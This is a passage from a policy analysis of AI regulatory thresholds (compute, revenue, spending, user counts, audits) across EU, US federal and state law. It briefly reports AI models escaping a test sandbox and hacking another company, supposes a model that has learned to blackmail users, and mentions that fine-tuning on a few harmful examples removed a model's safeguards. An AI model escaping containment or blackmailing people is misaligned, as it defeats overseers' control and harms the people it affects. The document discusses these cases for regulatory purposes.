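Even honest banks may rate the same use differently, because each chooses its own scale. Auditors had percentages in their firms' manuals to keep their thresholds similar, but banks have nothing as definite for AI. MAS could give 20 banks the same ten descriptions of AI uses and compare their ratings. If half rated a lending tool high and half rated it medium, MAS would know the ratings were not comparable and could publish examples to bring them closer together.

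A bank can rate only its own uses, so it cannot tell whether 30 other banks depend on the same model, with the same flaws. MAS could find out by collecting the banks' lists and sorting them by model, but every bank would have to name the model underneath each product. ASIFMA found it unclear whether several agents running on one system would need separate entries. They should have separate entries that name the shared system, so that MAS can see what each agent does and how many depend on the same model.

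## Thresholds set by the model's training compute

A bank can rate a use of AI only after somebody has thought of it. But a model may be able to help people break into computer networks before its developer has sold it to anyone. The EU, the US federal government and California have therefore also written rules that depend on a property of the model itself, mostly its *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it.

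### What training compute measures

Developers of language models can estimate training compute with a simple formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The *parameters* are the numbers that training adjusts, and the *tokens* are the words and parts of words in the training text. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, or 12 followed by 24 zeros. The training would take about five weeks on 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips running at 40% of their top speed.

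The developer chooses the size of the model and the amount of training text in advance, so a law based on compute can apply before the model exists, while one based on abilities has to wait until there is a model to test. Compute has also tracked ability well enough that Epoch AI, a research group, calls it a useful proxy. Large training runs are expensive, so a high threshold leaves out universities and most start-ups.

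The EU's threshold is 10²⁵ operations. American measures have mostly used 10²⁶, ten times as many. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report models above that threshold, until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The AI Diffusion Framework, a set of export rules that the Trump administration later abandoned, used the same number (Kumar and Manning, 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*). California's SB 53 also uses it, combined with a revenue test.

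### The EU's number is a presumption

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". They must test the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has capabilities that create systemic risk. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross this threshold, but can argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists.

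This is close to how auditors use 5% of profit. The number is a starting point, and other factors can change the result in either direction. Annex XIII of the Act lists those factors, which include the model's size, training data, types of input and output, test performance, autonomy and number of users. Like the SEC's list of qualitative factors, the annex has no weights, so two careful officials could reach different conclusions about the same model.

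One factor, a model's impact on the EU market, has its own threshold. The Act presumes that this impact is high if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. This is the closest the EU's rules come to adding up small risks across many uses of one model. A model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations might do little harm in any single business, but a fault in it would reach all 10,000 at once.

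The count is crude, though, because an advertising agency and a national health service that ranks 200,000 patients a day each count as one business user. The annex also lists the number of registered end users as a criterion, but patients don't register with the company whose model ranks them. And a developer that lets anyone download its model may not know how many businesses use it. The Commission would do better to ask large deployers which models they depend on, much as a banking supervisor could collect banks' lists of AI uses.

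### When a customer's changes create a new model

Many companies *fine-tune* an existing model, which means training it further on their own data. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, such a company counts as the provider of a new model if it significantly changes the original's abilities, generality or systemic risk. The indicative threshold for a significant change is using more than a third of the original's training compute.

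Suppose the hospital fine-tunes the 200-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens of old triage notes. By the formula above, that takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations, or 1/100,000 of the compute used in the original training. This is far below the threshold, and the hospital should not be held responsible for a model that someone else built almost entirely. It may still have duties under the Act's separate rules for high-risk uses.

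Few of those who modify a model will know how much compute was used to train the original, because providers rarely publish the figure. The guidelines therefore set a fallback of one third of the Act's own threshold, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for a model with systemic risk. If the original took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, a third of its compute would be 10²⁵, about three times the fallback. A customer who modifies the model can therefore take on duties only because the provider didn't publish the figure.

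More seriously, small changes can be dangerous. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, broke the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. This took very little compute. Because the one-third line is only indicative, the Commission could still call such a change significant. It would be sensible to state this in the guidelines, since removing a safeguard is a qualitative factor that should override the compute threshold.

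### Powerful models below the line

In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave the public a rare chance to test the American threshold by disclosing that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, adds that these include some models that advanced the frontier, and that public estimates of Claude's training compute have typically been too high.

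This case does not seem to result from counting only the main training run, which is one way a developer might get under the threshold. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish confirmed that the figure includes later training, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. California's definition also counts this training.

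Which duties a developer would no longer have depends on whether it has ever crossed the compute threshold. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page gives the legal definition of a "frontier developer" as someone who has trained, or started to train, a model above 10²⁶ operations. One such model is therefore enough to bring a company under the law, but most of the duties apply only to models above the threshold. The table applies this to the main duties that the National Law Review lists. The first two also depend on the company's revenue.

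| Duty | Company that has never crossed 10²⁶ | Company that has crossed it, for a new model below the line |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks | None | The framework need not cover the new model |
| Send the state regular assessments of risks from using models internally | None | The assessments need not cover the new model |
| Publish a transparency report with each release | None | No report on the new model |
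| Report critical safety incidents | None | No report if only the new model was involved |

Anthropic may belong in the right-hand column. Kaplan wrote "most", not "all", and Vladimir Nesov, commenting on the LessWrong post, points out that Mythos and Fable could still be above the compute threshold. Anthropic would probably keep publishing safety reports about its other models, but California could not penalise it for stopping. The middle column is more worrying because a new company that learned to train as efficiently could release equally capable models and have none of these duties.

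Far fewer duties would lapse in the EU, because its threshold of 10²⁵ operations is a tenth of California's. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would be well above it. Kaplan also wrote that many of the models used "considerably less" than 10²⁶, so some may fall below the EU threshold too. The Commission could still designate those models under Annex XIII, whereas California's definition has no such override.

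A lower compute threshold would not close every gap. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and hacked another company. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI did not have to tell California, because the state's law covers only incidents that injure people or cause catastrophic harm and excludes this kind of safety test.

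### Should the line go up or down?

Companies keep buying more chips, so more models exceed any fixed compute threshold. Kumar and Manning forecast that between 103 and 306 models will have been trained with more than 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concludes from its own forecast that regulators must either cope with many models or raise the threshold. Both forecasts may be too high if they rest on the sort of outside estimates that Kaplan corrected, but the number of models above the threshold will probably still grow.

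Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, developers could match a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today with 1.7 × 10²⁵ in a year, and with less than 10²⁵ after about 15 months. A regulator who wanted to keep covering models of that ability would have to keep lowering the threshold.

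Whether to raise or lower the threshold depends on its purpose. If the purpose is to find the few most advanced models, whose abilities nobody yet understands, the threshold should rise as frontier models use more compute. Kumar and Manning also considered a relative threshold, which covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. They forecast that this would cover a fairly steady 14 to 16 models a year.

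A compute threshold set relative to the largest models rises as those models grow, just as an auditor's threshold set as a percentage of profit rises with profit. A rising threshold is hard to justify for a model that can help someone build a weapon, because the model does not become safer when another company trains a bigger one. Defenders may have better tools by then, but a regulator would need evidence of that before dropping the model from oversight. For dangers of this kind, the threshold should be based on the compute needed to produce the dangerous ability, and should fall as training becomes more efficient.

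California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027, and every year thereafter, whether to update the definitions. It has to consider how early a developer can tell that the law will apply, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Compute does well on the first two criteria, but Kaplan's correction of the public estimates suggests that it does badly on the third, because only the developer has the records. The department stopped taking public comments on June 1, 2026, six months before Kaplan's post, but it must still consider recent evidence.

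### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds mostly accept that compute is a poor measure of danger. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that regulators should use it only to pick out models that might be risky. Crossing a threshold would trigger a notification and closer scrutiny, such as model testing and a risk assessment, whose results would help decide what safeguards the model needs. They also want regulators to update the thresholds and add other measures. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned after vetoing an earlier AI bill, similarly treats compute as an initial screen that is easy to apply.

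This is a good answer to the complaint that a compute threshold catches harmless models. If a company uses 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model that only predicts the weather, it files a notice, an official reads it, and little is lost. It is a much weaker answer to Kaplan's finding, because nobody looks at models below the threshold, so later tests cannot catch the ones it wrongly missed. Newsom objected similarly when he vetoed the earlier bill, warning that a focus on the largest models "could give the public a false sense of security".

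Regulators should set the first threshold low, like the auditor's "clearly trivial" threshold, and require only a short notice from providers whose models cross it. Even if 300 models crossed 10²⁵ FLOP by 2028, a regulator could read 300 short notices. Heavier duties could then depend on test results. A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would have to determine by itself which models face those duties, and Anthropic's models show that it is not accurate enough for that.

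The threshold should also leave a margin, as performance materiality does. If a regulator can revise the threshold only once a year, it should start at about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations, so that a year later it still covers models as capable as those that take 10²⁶ operations to train today.

### Closing the loopholes

A threshold also needs rules about what to count. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, examine several ways to make a model more capable without much additional training compute, such as fine-tuning it or reusing parts of an older one. California addresses some of these by adding the compute used for the original training to the compute the developer uses to modify the model afterwards. If a company spends 8 × 10²⁵ operations on the first stage and 3 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the model is covered.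 The AI Act also counts the compute used to generate artificial training data. Adding everything up is equivalent to the auditor's iron curtain method, and it stops a developer from avoiding the threshold by building a large model in small steps.

*Distillation*, in which a developer trains a large model and then uses its outputs to train a small one, is harder to deal with. The large model might take 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train and the small one only 5 × 10²⁴, although the small one gains much of the large one's ability. Counting all of the large model's training compute toward the small model's total would bring far too many models under oversight, because many harmless models have been trained on a few pages of a chatbot's answers. A regulator could instead presume that a distilled model needs the same oversight as the large model, and let the developer rebut this with tests showing that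 the dangerous abilities did not carry over.

Training compute doesn't include the compute used to run the model afterwards. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, shows that AI agents score higher in tests when they can use more compute on each task. A model's abilities therefore depend partly on the customer's budget. A criminal group that spends $50,000 on one attack may get more out of a model than the developer did in a test that stopped at $50. Regulators could require tests with high spending limits, at least for abilities such as hacking, where one success can do a lot of damage.

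Measuring *pretraining loss* instead of compute might avoid some of these problems. Pretraining loss is how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that developers set themselves limits based partly on it. Loss reflects how much a model has learned, so training more efficiently would not keep a model under the limit. But Kaplan notes that it leaves out reinforcement learning, which is where models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. A regulator who replaced compute with loss would therefore miss what models learn at that stage.

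### Holding back models without a number

In 2026 the US government began to intervene in individual model releases without a published threshold. In June, the Trump administration asked OpenAI to release its GPT-5.6 model in stages. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government wanted to approve access customer by customer, citing security concerns.

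The government apparently treated Anthropic's Mythos 5 more harshly. *GPT-5.6与Mythos5，第一代白宫“许可”的模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news site Huxiu, reports that the government abruptly halted the model, then let Anthropic offer it only to some network defenders and operators of critical infrastructure. The Commerce Department reportedly used export controls to deny access to foreign nationals, even those working in the United States, because officials feared that foreign armies and intelligence services would exploit it.

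Officials have not described this as licensing. In July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was deciding which companies could use the newest models, while a White House official said it does not approve private companies' releases (ChinaTechNews, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). In August, the White House finished a voluntary framework for testing advanced models but did not publish it (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). In October, Conner still could not establish which models the framework covers or who is allowed to read it (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026).

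The only criteria on record are therefore general ones, namely security and the risk of misuse by foreign governments. This approach has the advantage over a compute threshold that officials can respond to what a model can do, so a model that is good at hacking gets their attention even if it took far fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

But a developer can't tell in advance whether the government will hold back its model, which is a serious problem when the model was very expensive to build and rivals may overtake it within months. Companies complained that the SEC's 1999 bulletin was unpredictable even though it gave them a list of factors, which AI developers don't have. Outsiders also can't check whether the government treats similar models alike. Huxiu reports that the Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a dispute over military uses of its models. Without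 written criteria, outsiders can't rule out that this dispute affected the decision on Mythos 5.

The government could name the abilities it tests for, and roughly what result leads to a delay, without publishing the questions. It has good reasons to keep some details secret, because developers could train their models to pass published hacking tests, and attackers might learn something from them too.

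California may soon face the same choice in law. In November 2026, state officials recommended baseline standards for all AI companies, independent testing throughout a model's life and the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). A fixed compute threshold would be a poor test for an emergency, since the danger may come from a model of any size. Lawmakers could instead require whoever orders a shutdown to record the evidence at the time and publish it once the danger has passed, so that a court could judge whether the order was justified.

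## Thresholds set by the provider

Only a company can carry out an order to shut down a model. The same is true of many everyday precautions, such as vetting staff and protecting the model's files from theft. Some lawmakers and researchers therefore want duties to depend on features of the company, usually its revenue or its spending on AI. Financial regulators also consider how many others rely on a company.

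### Dangers that never reach a customer

Ball and Ramakrishnan make the fullest case for regulating the company. They start with dangers that can arise before a model has any customers. A developer might guard a secret training method so badly that a foreign government steals it. An employee might sabotage the company's safety systems, or managers might quietly abolish the internal checks meant to prevent this. The company might also keep a powerful model to itself and use it to trade on financial markets. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that a use-based rule could cover the trading, but the other failures involve no use that a regulator could rate.

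A rule about individual models would also miss some dangers. Suppose a developer has a skilled autonomous agent that contains no secret information about biological weapons, and a much weaker model that contains some. Each might look acceptable when tested alone, but the two could be dangerous if used together. Whether they are used together depends on how the company runs its systems.

Users can rarely detect a fault that a model picked up in training. If a model has learned to blackmail people, its users may be the victims, so it makes little sense to give them the job of preventing it.

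Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that the leading AI companies change more slowly than their models. They compare drugs with banking. A drug that has left the factory rarely becomes more dangerous because of what its maker does later, so regulators can approve it as a product. A bank can turn a safe financial product into a risky one overnight if its internal processes fail, so regulators supervise the bank. An AI developer is more like a bank, because it has to keep defending its models against new attacks after release.

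Regulating the company also avoids having to define a "new model". Developers constantly adjust and combine existing models, so a law that requires a report on each new model has to specify which changes make a model new. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that developers could instead report at regular intervals on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies in anything they are training, storing or offering. They would also report big decisions between these regular reports. This is an improvement, but the developer would still be the first to decide which abilities are "major".

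Another advantage is that the company's duties don't depend on what its tests find. If a law applied only to models with proven dangerous abilities, developers would have a reason not to test for those abilities.

### A threshold of $1 billion a year

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample law covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Only work on broadly capable models counts, so spending on AI for weather forecasting would not. The $1 billion figure is an illustration, and Ball and Ramakrishnan would also consider counting only spending on computing power, or combining a spending test with a compute test.

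Outsiders can check spending more easily than compute. Listed companies publish what they spend on research, and financial auditors examine the accounts, whereas only the developer has the records of its training runs. But the published total may not separate general-purpose AI from other research, so the company has to decide which salaries and chips to count as general-purpose AI. Suppose a developer spends $1.01 billion on general-purpose AI but labels $20 million of it as ordinary software. The error is 2%, but it takes the company below the threshold. SEC staff listed compliance with regulations among the factors that can make a small error material, and anyone auditing this figure should take the same view.

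Spending also measures effort, which is only loosely related to danger. If the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, a model that costs $600 million in computing today would cost about $100 million next year. A fixed spending threshold would still cover the leading companies, but more and more companies below it could do what the leaders did a year or two earlier.

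Ball and Ramakrishnan concede much of this. They think rules for the largest developers would still be necessary, but might not be enough, if smaller companies' models could help many people make biological weapons. They admit they have no very good answer for models behind the frontier. Strict limits on who may possess such models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international agreement, so they put more weight on strengthening critical infrastructure against attack. They also leave room for some rules based on use. They don't consider narrow tools such as software that processes insurance claims.

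### Three states with the same revenue test

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that combine a company test with a compute test. Under the definitions in California's SB 53 (reprinted by Counsel Stack), a "large frontier developer" has crossed the compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations and, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

New York's RAISE Act originally used the cost of training a model as its test. The final version adopted California's test instead, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS. Illinois followed with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes as closely tracking the California and New York laws.

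All three laws require large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which means roughly incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. They differ in the details:

| | California | New York, as amended | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Deadline if people are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
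| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Outside assessment | Company discloses whether it used one | Company discloses whether it used one | Yearly independent audit |
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; audits from January 2028 |

The audit is the most important difference. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Illinois is the first state to require one. California and New York both considered mandatory outside assessments but dropped them, which CSIS attributes to industry opposition. Developers have until 2028 to prepare, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

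Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the US AI market (Dougherty, 2026). A developer is unlikely to run a separate safety programme for those states, so their laws may work much like a national standard.

It is harder to tell which companies they cover. Using public estimates from May 2026, CSIS found three models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, all from OpenAI or xAI. Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* names Anthropic as covered by the Illinois law. Anthropic easily passes the revenue test, but outsiders can't tell whether it passes the compute test. Kaplan, its chief science officer, wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, but did not say whether any model took more. Combining the two tests therefore brings back the weakness of compute thresholds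 that Ball and Ramakrishnan wanted to avoid.

### What Congress might do

As of early December 2026, no federal law sets safety duties for frontier developers. The government has relied on voluntary agreements with five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI) to test their models before release. President Trump has tried to discourage state laws, and a December 2025 order created a task force to challenge them in court.

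In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). They followed it in July with a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as referred to committee, with three sponsors from each party.

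The Senate has its own draft bill, which Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports would give AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. But in September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus, and Trump still opposed regulation. Democrats are due to control both chambers from January, and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks this could bring a federal standard. Bills that have not passed will lapse when the new Congress meets, so the FRONTIER Act's sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

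The bill is still worth examining, because it turns the idea of a provider-based threshold into a graded system. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out three tiers, each of which adds duties to the one before:

| Tier | Test | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started to train, a model above 10²⁶ operations | Publish a transparency report with each new frontier model; report critical incidents |
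| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Publish and follow a risk framework; have a yearly independent audit |
| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years | Let a licensed outside organisation assess its safety continuously |

The second tier's spending test resembles Ball and Ramakrishnan's, but its threshold of $1 billion over three years averages $333 million a year, about a third of their figure.

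The tests also differ in how soon they apply to a new company. Suppose a company starts in January 2027 with $6 billion from investors and immediately begins training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. It spends $200 million a month and uses its models only internally until January 2028, when it begins selling access, which brings in $100 million a month.

| Test | When the company counts as large |
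|---|---|
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample law | January 2027, because it plans to spend over $1 billion that year |
| FRONTIER Act, if it were in force | February 2028, after its first month of revenue |
| California, New York and Illinois | January 2029, after its first full year of revenue |

The company could use a powerful model internally throughout 2027 without meeting either revenue test. It would also be exempt from California's duty to assess the risks of internal use, which applies only to large developers. This is a serious gap, because internal use is one of the main reasons for regulating the company. Lawmakers could close it by dropping the revenue test and relying on planned spending.

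The bill would also let officials raise its thresholds but not lower them. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require a review at least every two years to decide whether an increase is warranted. As training becomes cheaper, the thresholds might need to fall to cover the same dangers, and only Congress could lower them. An auditor who learns that profit will be lower than expected has to lower the materiality threshold, and the officials who review the bill's thresholds should be able to lower them too.

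### When benefits count against catastrophes

For the largest developers, the outside organisation would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. This resembles the test in *Basic v Levinson*, which also considers probability and size, but it lets benefits offset risks, and SEC staff forbid that kind of offsetting in company accounts.

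Suppose a model brings benefits of $60 billion a year and has a 5% chance each year of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected loss is $50 billion, so the model passes. Now suppose the developer could cut the chance to 1% by spending $2 billion. That would reduce the expected loss by $40 billion, but the model has already passed, so the test gives the developer no reason to do it. A better test would compare the cost of each further precaution with the expected loss it would prevent. The probabilities would be as hard to check as the electricity company's estimate of its blackout risk.

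The bill counts only catastrophes that arise from a single incident. If a flaw in a model delayed treatment for one patient at each of 200 hospitals, the harm would not count, even if all 200 died. The bill regulates the company but has no rule for adding up harm across the company's many ordinary customers. It leaves that harm to other laws, and it expressly preserves state rules on how deployers use AI. Colorado's law on loans and housing would probably survive, but the parts of the California, New York and Illinois laws that overlap with the bill might not.

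### Small developers with influential models

A provider's size is a poor guide if a small company can build an influential model. The California Report on Frontier AI Policy gives the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. DeepSeek reportedly spent only about $6 million on training its R1 model, though CSIS notes that the work leading up to R1 seems to have cost much more. A revenue test could also miss a developer that gives its model away, because it may have many users but little revenue.

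A bill in Michigan tries to deal with this by counting the experiments as well as the final training run. It would cover a developer that spent more than $5 million on computing for one model and more than $100 million on all its models over 12 months. These thresholds would be more likely to cover a company like DeepSeek, but they would also cover many companies whose models are harmless.

The law could also let officials add a company that the threshold misses. An early version of SB 53 would have required California's attorney general to report to the legislature if smaller developers posed a catastrophic risk, and to propose a response. The legislature would then have needed to pass a new law to give those developers the same duties as larger ones. The final law left out this provision. The EU's power to designate individual models is faster and would suit a small developer with one dangerous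 model, but officials would need evidence about a company that has no duty to provide any.

### Large companies that barely use AI

A test based on revenue alone would cover a supermarket chain that uses a chatbot to answer questions about opening hours. The state laws avoid this by covering only companies that have also trained a frontier model, and Ball and Ramakrishnan avoid it by counting only spending on general-purpose AI.

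The state laws may still cover more companies than lawmakers intended, because SB 53 counts the original training run along with any later fine-tuning. If a bank downloads a free model that took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train and fine-tunes it on its own documents, the law could be read to mean that the bank has trained a frontier model. A large bank would easily exceed the revenue threshold. A court might reject this reading, but a clearer law would count the original compute only against the company that did the original training, unless the later changes were substantial. The FRONTIER Act uses similar wording, but few banks would meet its $1 billion spending threshold.

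### Splitting a company to stay small

A company that spends $2.4 billion a year on AI could divide the work among three subsidiaries that spend $800 million each. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators have long dealt with this tactic. Banking supervisors treat companies under common control as one, and labour law has a similar test for connected employers. They expect any attempt to split up a frontier company would be obvious, because there are so few of them.

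The state laws and the FRONTIER Act count affiliates together, but the federal bill defines affiliates as companies linked by control "through an intermediary". Read literally, this leaves out a subsidiary that the parent owns directly. This is presumably a drafting mistake, since laws usually cover both direct and indirect control, but a company's lawyers could use it.

Control can also be hard to prove, as Enron's hidden support for the Chewco partnership showed. An AI company could similarly pay for a separate laboratory with its own directors and owners. To detect this, a regulator would need to know who supplies the laboratory's money, chips and staff, and who can use its models.

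### Designating companies that others depend on

Revenue and spending are indirect signs of how much damage a company could do. Financial regulators sometimes directly assess how a company's failure would affect everyone else.

After the 2008 financial crisis, the US Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a committee of regulators. The Council can place a company that is not a bank under Federal Reserve supervision if the company's financial distress could threaten US financial stability. It first screened for companies with at least $50 billion in assets that also met one of several other thresholds, such as $20 billion in debt. It then studied those companies in detail before deciding whether to place them under supervision.

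The Council designated MetLife, a life insurer, in December 2014, and MetLife sued. In *MetLife v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2016), a federal judge cancelled the designation. The Council had promised in its guidance to consider how vulnerable a company was to distress, but it had assumed MetLife's distress and considered only the consequences. It had also not estimated the losses that other companies would suffer, and it had refused to consider what designation would cost MetLife. The government dropped its appeal in 2018, and by the end of that year no company of this kind was still designated.

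An AI regulator could easily lose a case in the same way. It might show that thousands of businesses would stop working if a provider failed, but struggle to show how likely that failure was. If the law is meant to cover unlikely disasters, it should make clear that the regulator doesn't have to prove how likely they are. The regulator should still estimate the damage and the cost of the new duties, since the judge objected that both estimates were missing.

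Designation can also change a company's behaviour. GE Capital, the lending arm of General Electric, sold much of its business and persuaded the Council to lift its designation. The sales probably made the financial system safer. But an AI provider that wanted to avoid designation might stop serving hospitals, even if its model was the best one for them.

The EU relies less on predictions when it decides which technology suppliers to its financial sector need oversight. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, banks, insurers and other financial firms keep registers of their technology contracts. Supervisors use these registers to find the suppliers that many firms rely on for important functions and could not easily replace. The suppliers can object before the supervisors decide. The first list, published in November 2025, named 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud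 and Microsoft.

This method could find AI providers that revenue tests would miss. Suppose 40 of a country's 50 emergency departments use triage tools built on one small provider's model, and the provider earns $2 million a year from it. The provider would be far below every threshold in the US laws and bills, but a fault in its model could affect most of the country's emergency patients. The regulator could find it only if each hospital reported which model its tool uses and how long it would take to switch to another or return to triage by nurses. A provider with no customers would not appear in any register, so the regulator would still need a spending test to cover internal use.

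The EU's Digital Services Act sets a single user threshold, imposing extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Platforms have to publish their user numbers, so the European Commission can usually start from those.

Even a simple count of users can lead to a court case. Zalando, a German online fashion shop, had reported about 83 million monthly users, but argued that only about 31 million should count because it also sells its own stock and the rule concerns platforms that host other sellers. It could not show which users had seen other sellers' listings, and in 2025 the EU's General Court allowed the Commission to count them all. The result gives companies a reason to keep good records, as Colorado's presumption of material influence does.

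User numbers suit online platforms better than AI providers, because one business customer of an AI provider can matter far more than another.

### Auditing the whole company

Once a law covers a company, an assessor must decide how much of the company to examine. Brundage and colleagues recommend looking at the whole organisation, including its computing hardware, its internal use of AI and how managers make safety decisions. Ball and Ramakrishnan are among the paper's many authors, so the two works are not fully independent.

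The paper's main reason is what it calls an *abstraction error*, drawing a conclusion about the whole from a part or a simplified version of it. For example, a tester might find that a model refuses to help with hacking and conclude that the company has the danger under control. But employees may be using a version without the safeguards, or the company may protect the model's files so poorly that criminals could copy them and remove the safeguards. The test result would then be accurate but would not support the conclusion. Auditors of corporate groups face a similar problem because clean results from every subsidiary don't show that head office has combined the accounts correctly.

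Audits also differ in how far they rely on the company's word. Brundage and colleagues propose four *AI Assurance Levels*:

- **Level 1** matches the best current practice. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and mostly reaches conclusions about particular systems. The paper recommends this level for all frontier AI.
- **Level 2** gives the auditor more confidential information and covers more of the company. The paper recommends it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
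- **Levels 3 and 4** take progressively less on trust. At Level 4, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. Neither level is feasible yet.

A Level 1 audit could miss a document that the developer withheld, as Andersen did when it checked Chewco. A reader who saw only the word "audited" would not know how little the auditor had seen. Publishing the audit level with the result would help, though investors' poor understanding of materiality thresholds suggests that many readers would need the level explained.

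The paper defines frontier AI by performance, as general-purpose AI no more than a year behind the best available. A small developer with an excellent model would therefore need an audit, which the revenue tests would not require. Someone would have to measure performance to determine which models qualify, and the threshold would change every few months.

Brundage and colleagues also warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the assumptions behind each conclusion, and the conclusion would lapse as soon as one of those assumptions stopped being true. A yearly audit, like the one in Illinois, could be out of date for most of the year. Matters that change slowly, such as management, can wait for the next yearly review, but a major new model or a serious incident should prompt a new check.

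The audit also needs a standard to measure the company against. A financial auditor compares the accounts with rules that the company did not write, but the yearly audit in the FRONTIER Act would compare a large developer's conduct with its own framework. A company with a vague framework could therefore pass more easily than one that had made precise promises. To reduce this problem, the bill has officials set minimum requirements for frameworks. Brundage and colleagues would also have auditors compare companies with the best practice in the industry.

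Under the bill, developers would choose and pay their auditors, as Waste Management did. Neither side could have a financial interest in the other, but Andersen's fees alone were enough to create pressure. The bill has a stronger safeguard for the licensed organisations that assess very large developers. An organisation could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had pointed out the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. This would give assessors a good reason to resist their clients, but it may also tempt them to list every conceivable problem, which would make the serious ones hard to find.

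AVERI, the organisation where Brundage works, promotes audits of this kind and welcomed the bill. In a statement on Capitol Releases, its US policy director, Nat Purser, praised the "strong auditing provisions" but wanted some improvements.

### One supervisor for a company's own products

The EU also uses the provider's identity to decide who supervises a system. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, already oversees general-purpose models. The July 2026 amendment to the AI Act gives the office exclusive supervision of many AI systems built on such a model when the same company provides both. National authorities still supervise the exceptions, which include AI in regulated products.

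Suppose OpenAI sold its own tool for ranking job applicants, and a start-up sold a competing tool built on OpenAI's model. Both tools would be high-risk, and both companies would have the same duties, because these depend on what the tool is used for. But the AI Office would supervise OpenAI's tool, and a national authority would supervise the start-up's.

This arrangement makes it easier to trace faults in a large provider's own products, since one office can see both the model and the products. It helps less when the same fault appears in other companies' products. If the model marks down applicants who took a career break, the AI Office might learn this from OpenAI's tool while a national authority investigates the start-up without knowing the cause. National authorities would need to record which model each high-risk system uses and share that with the AI Office, which could then warn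 every authority whose companies rely on the same model.

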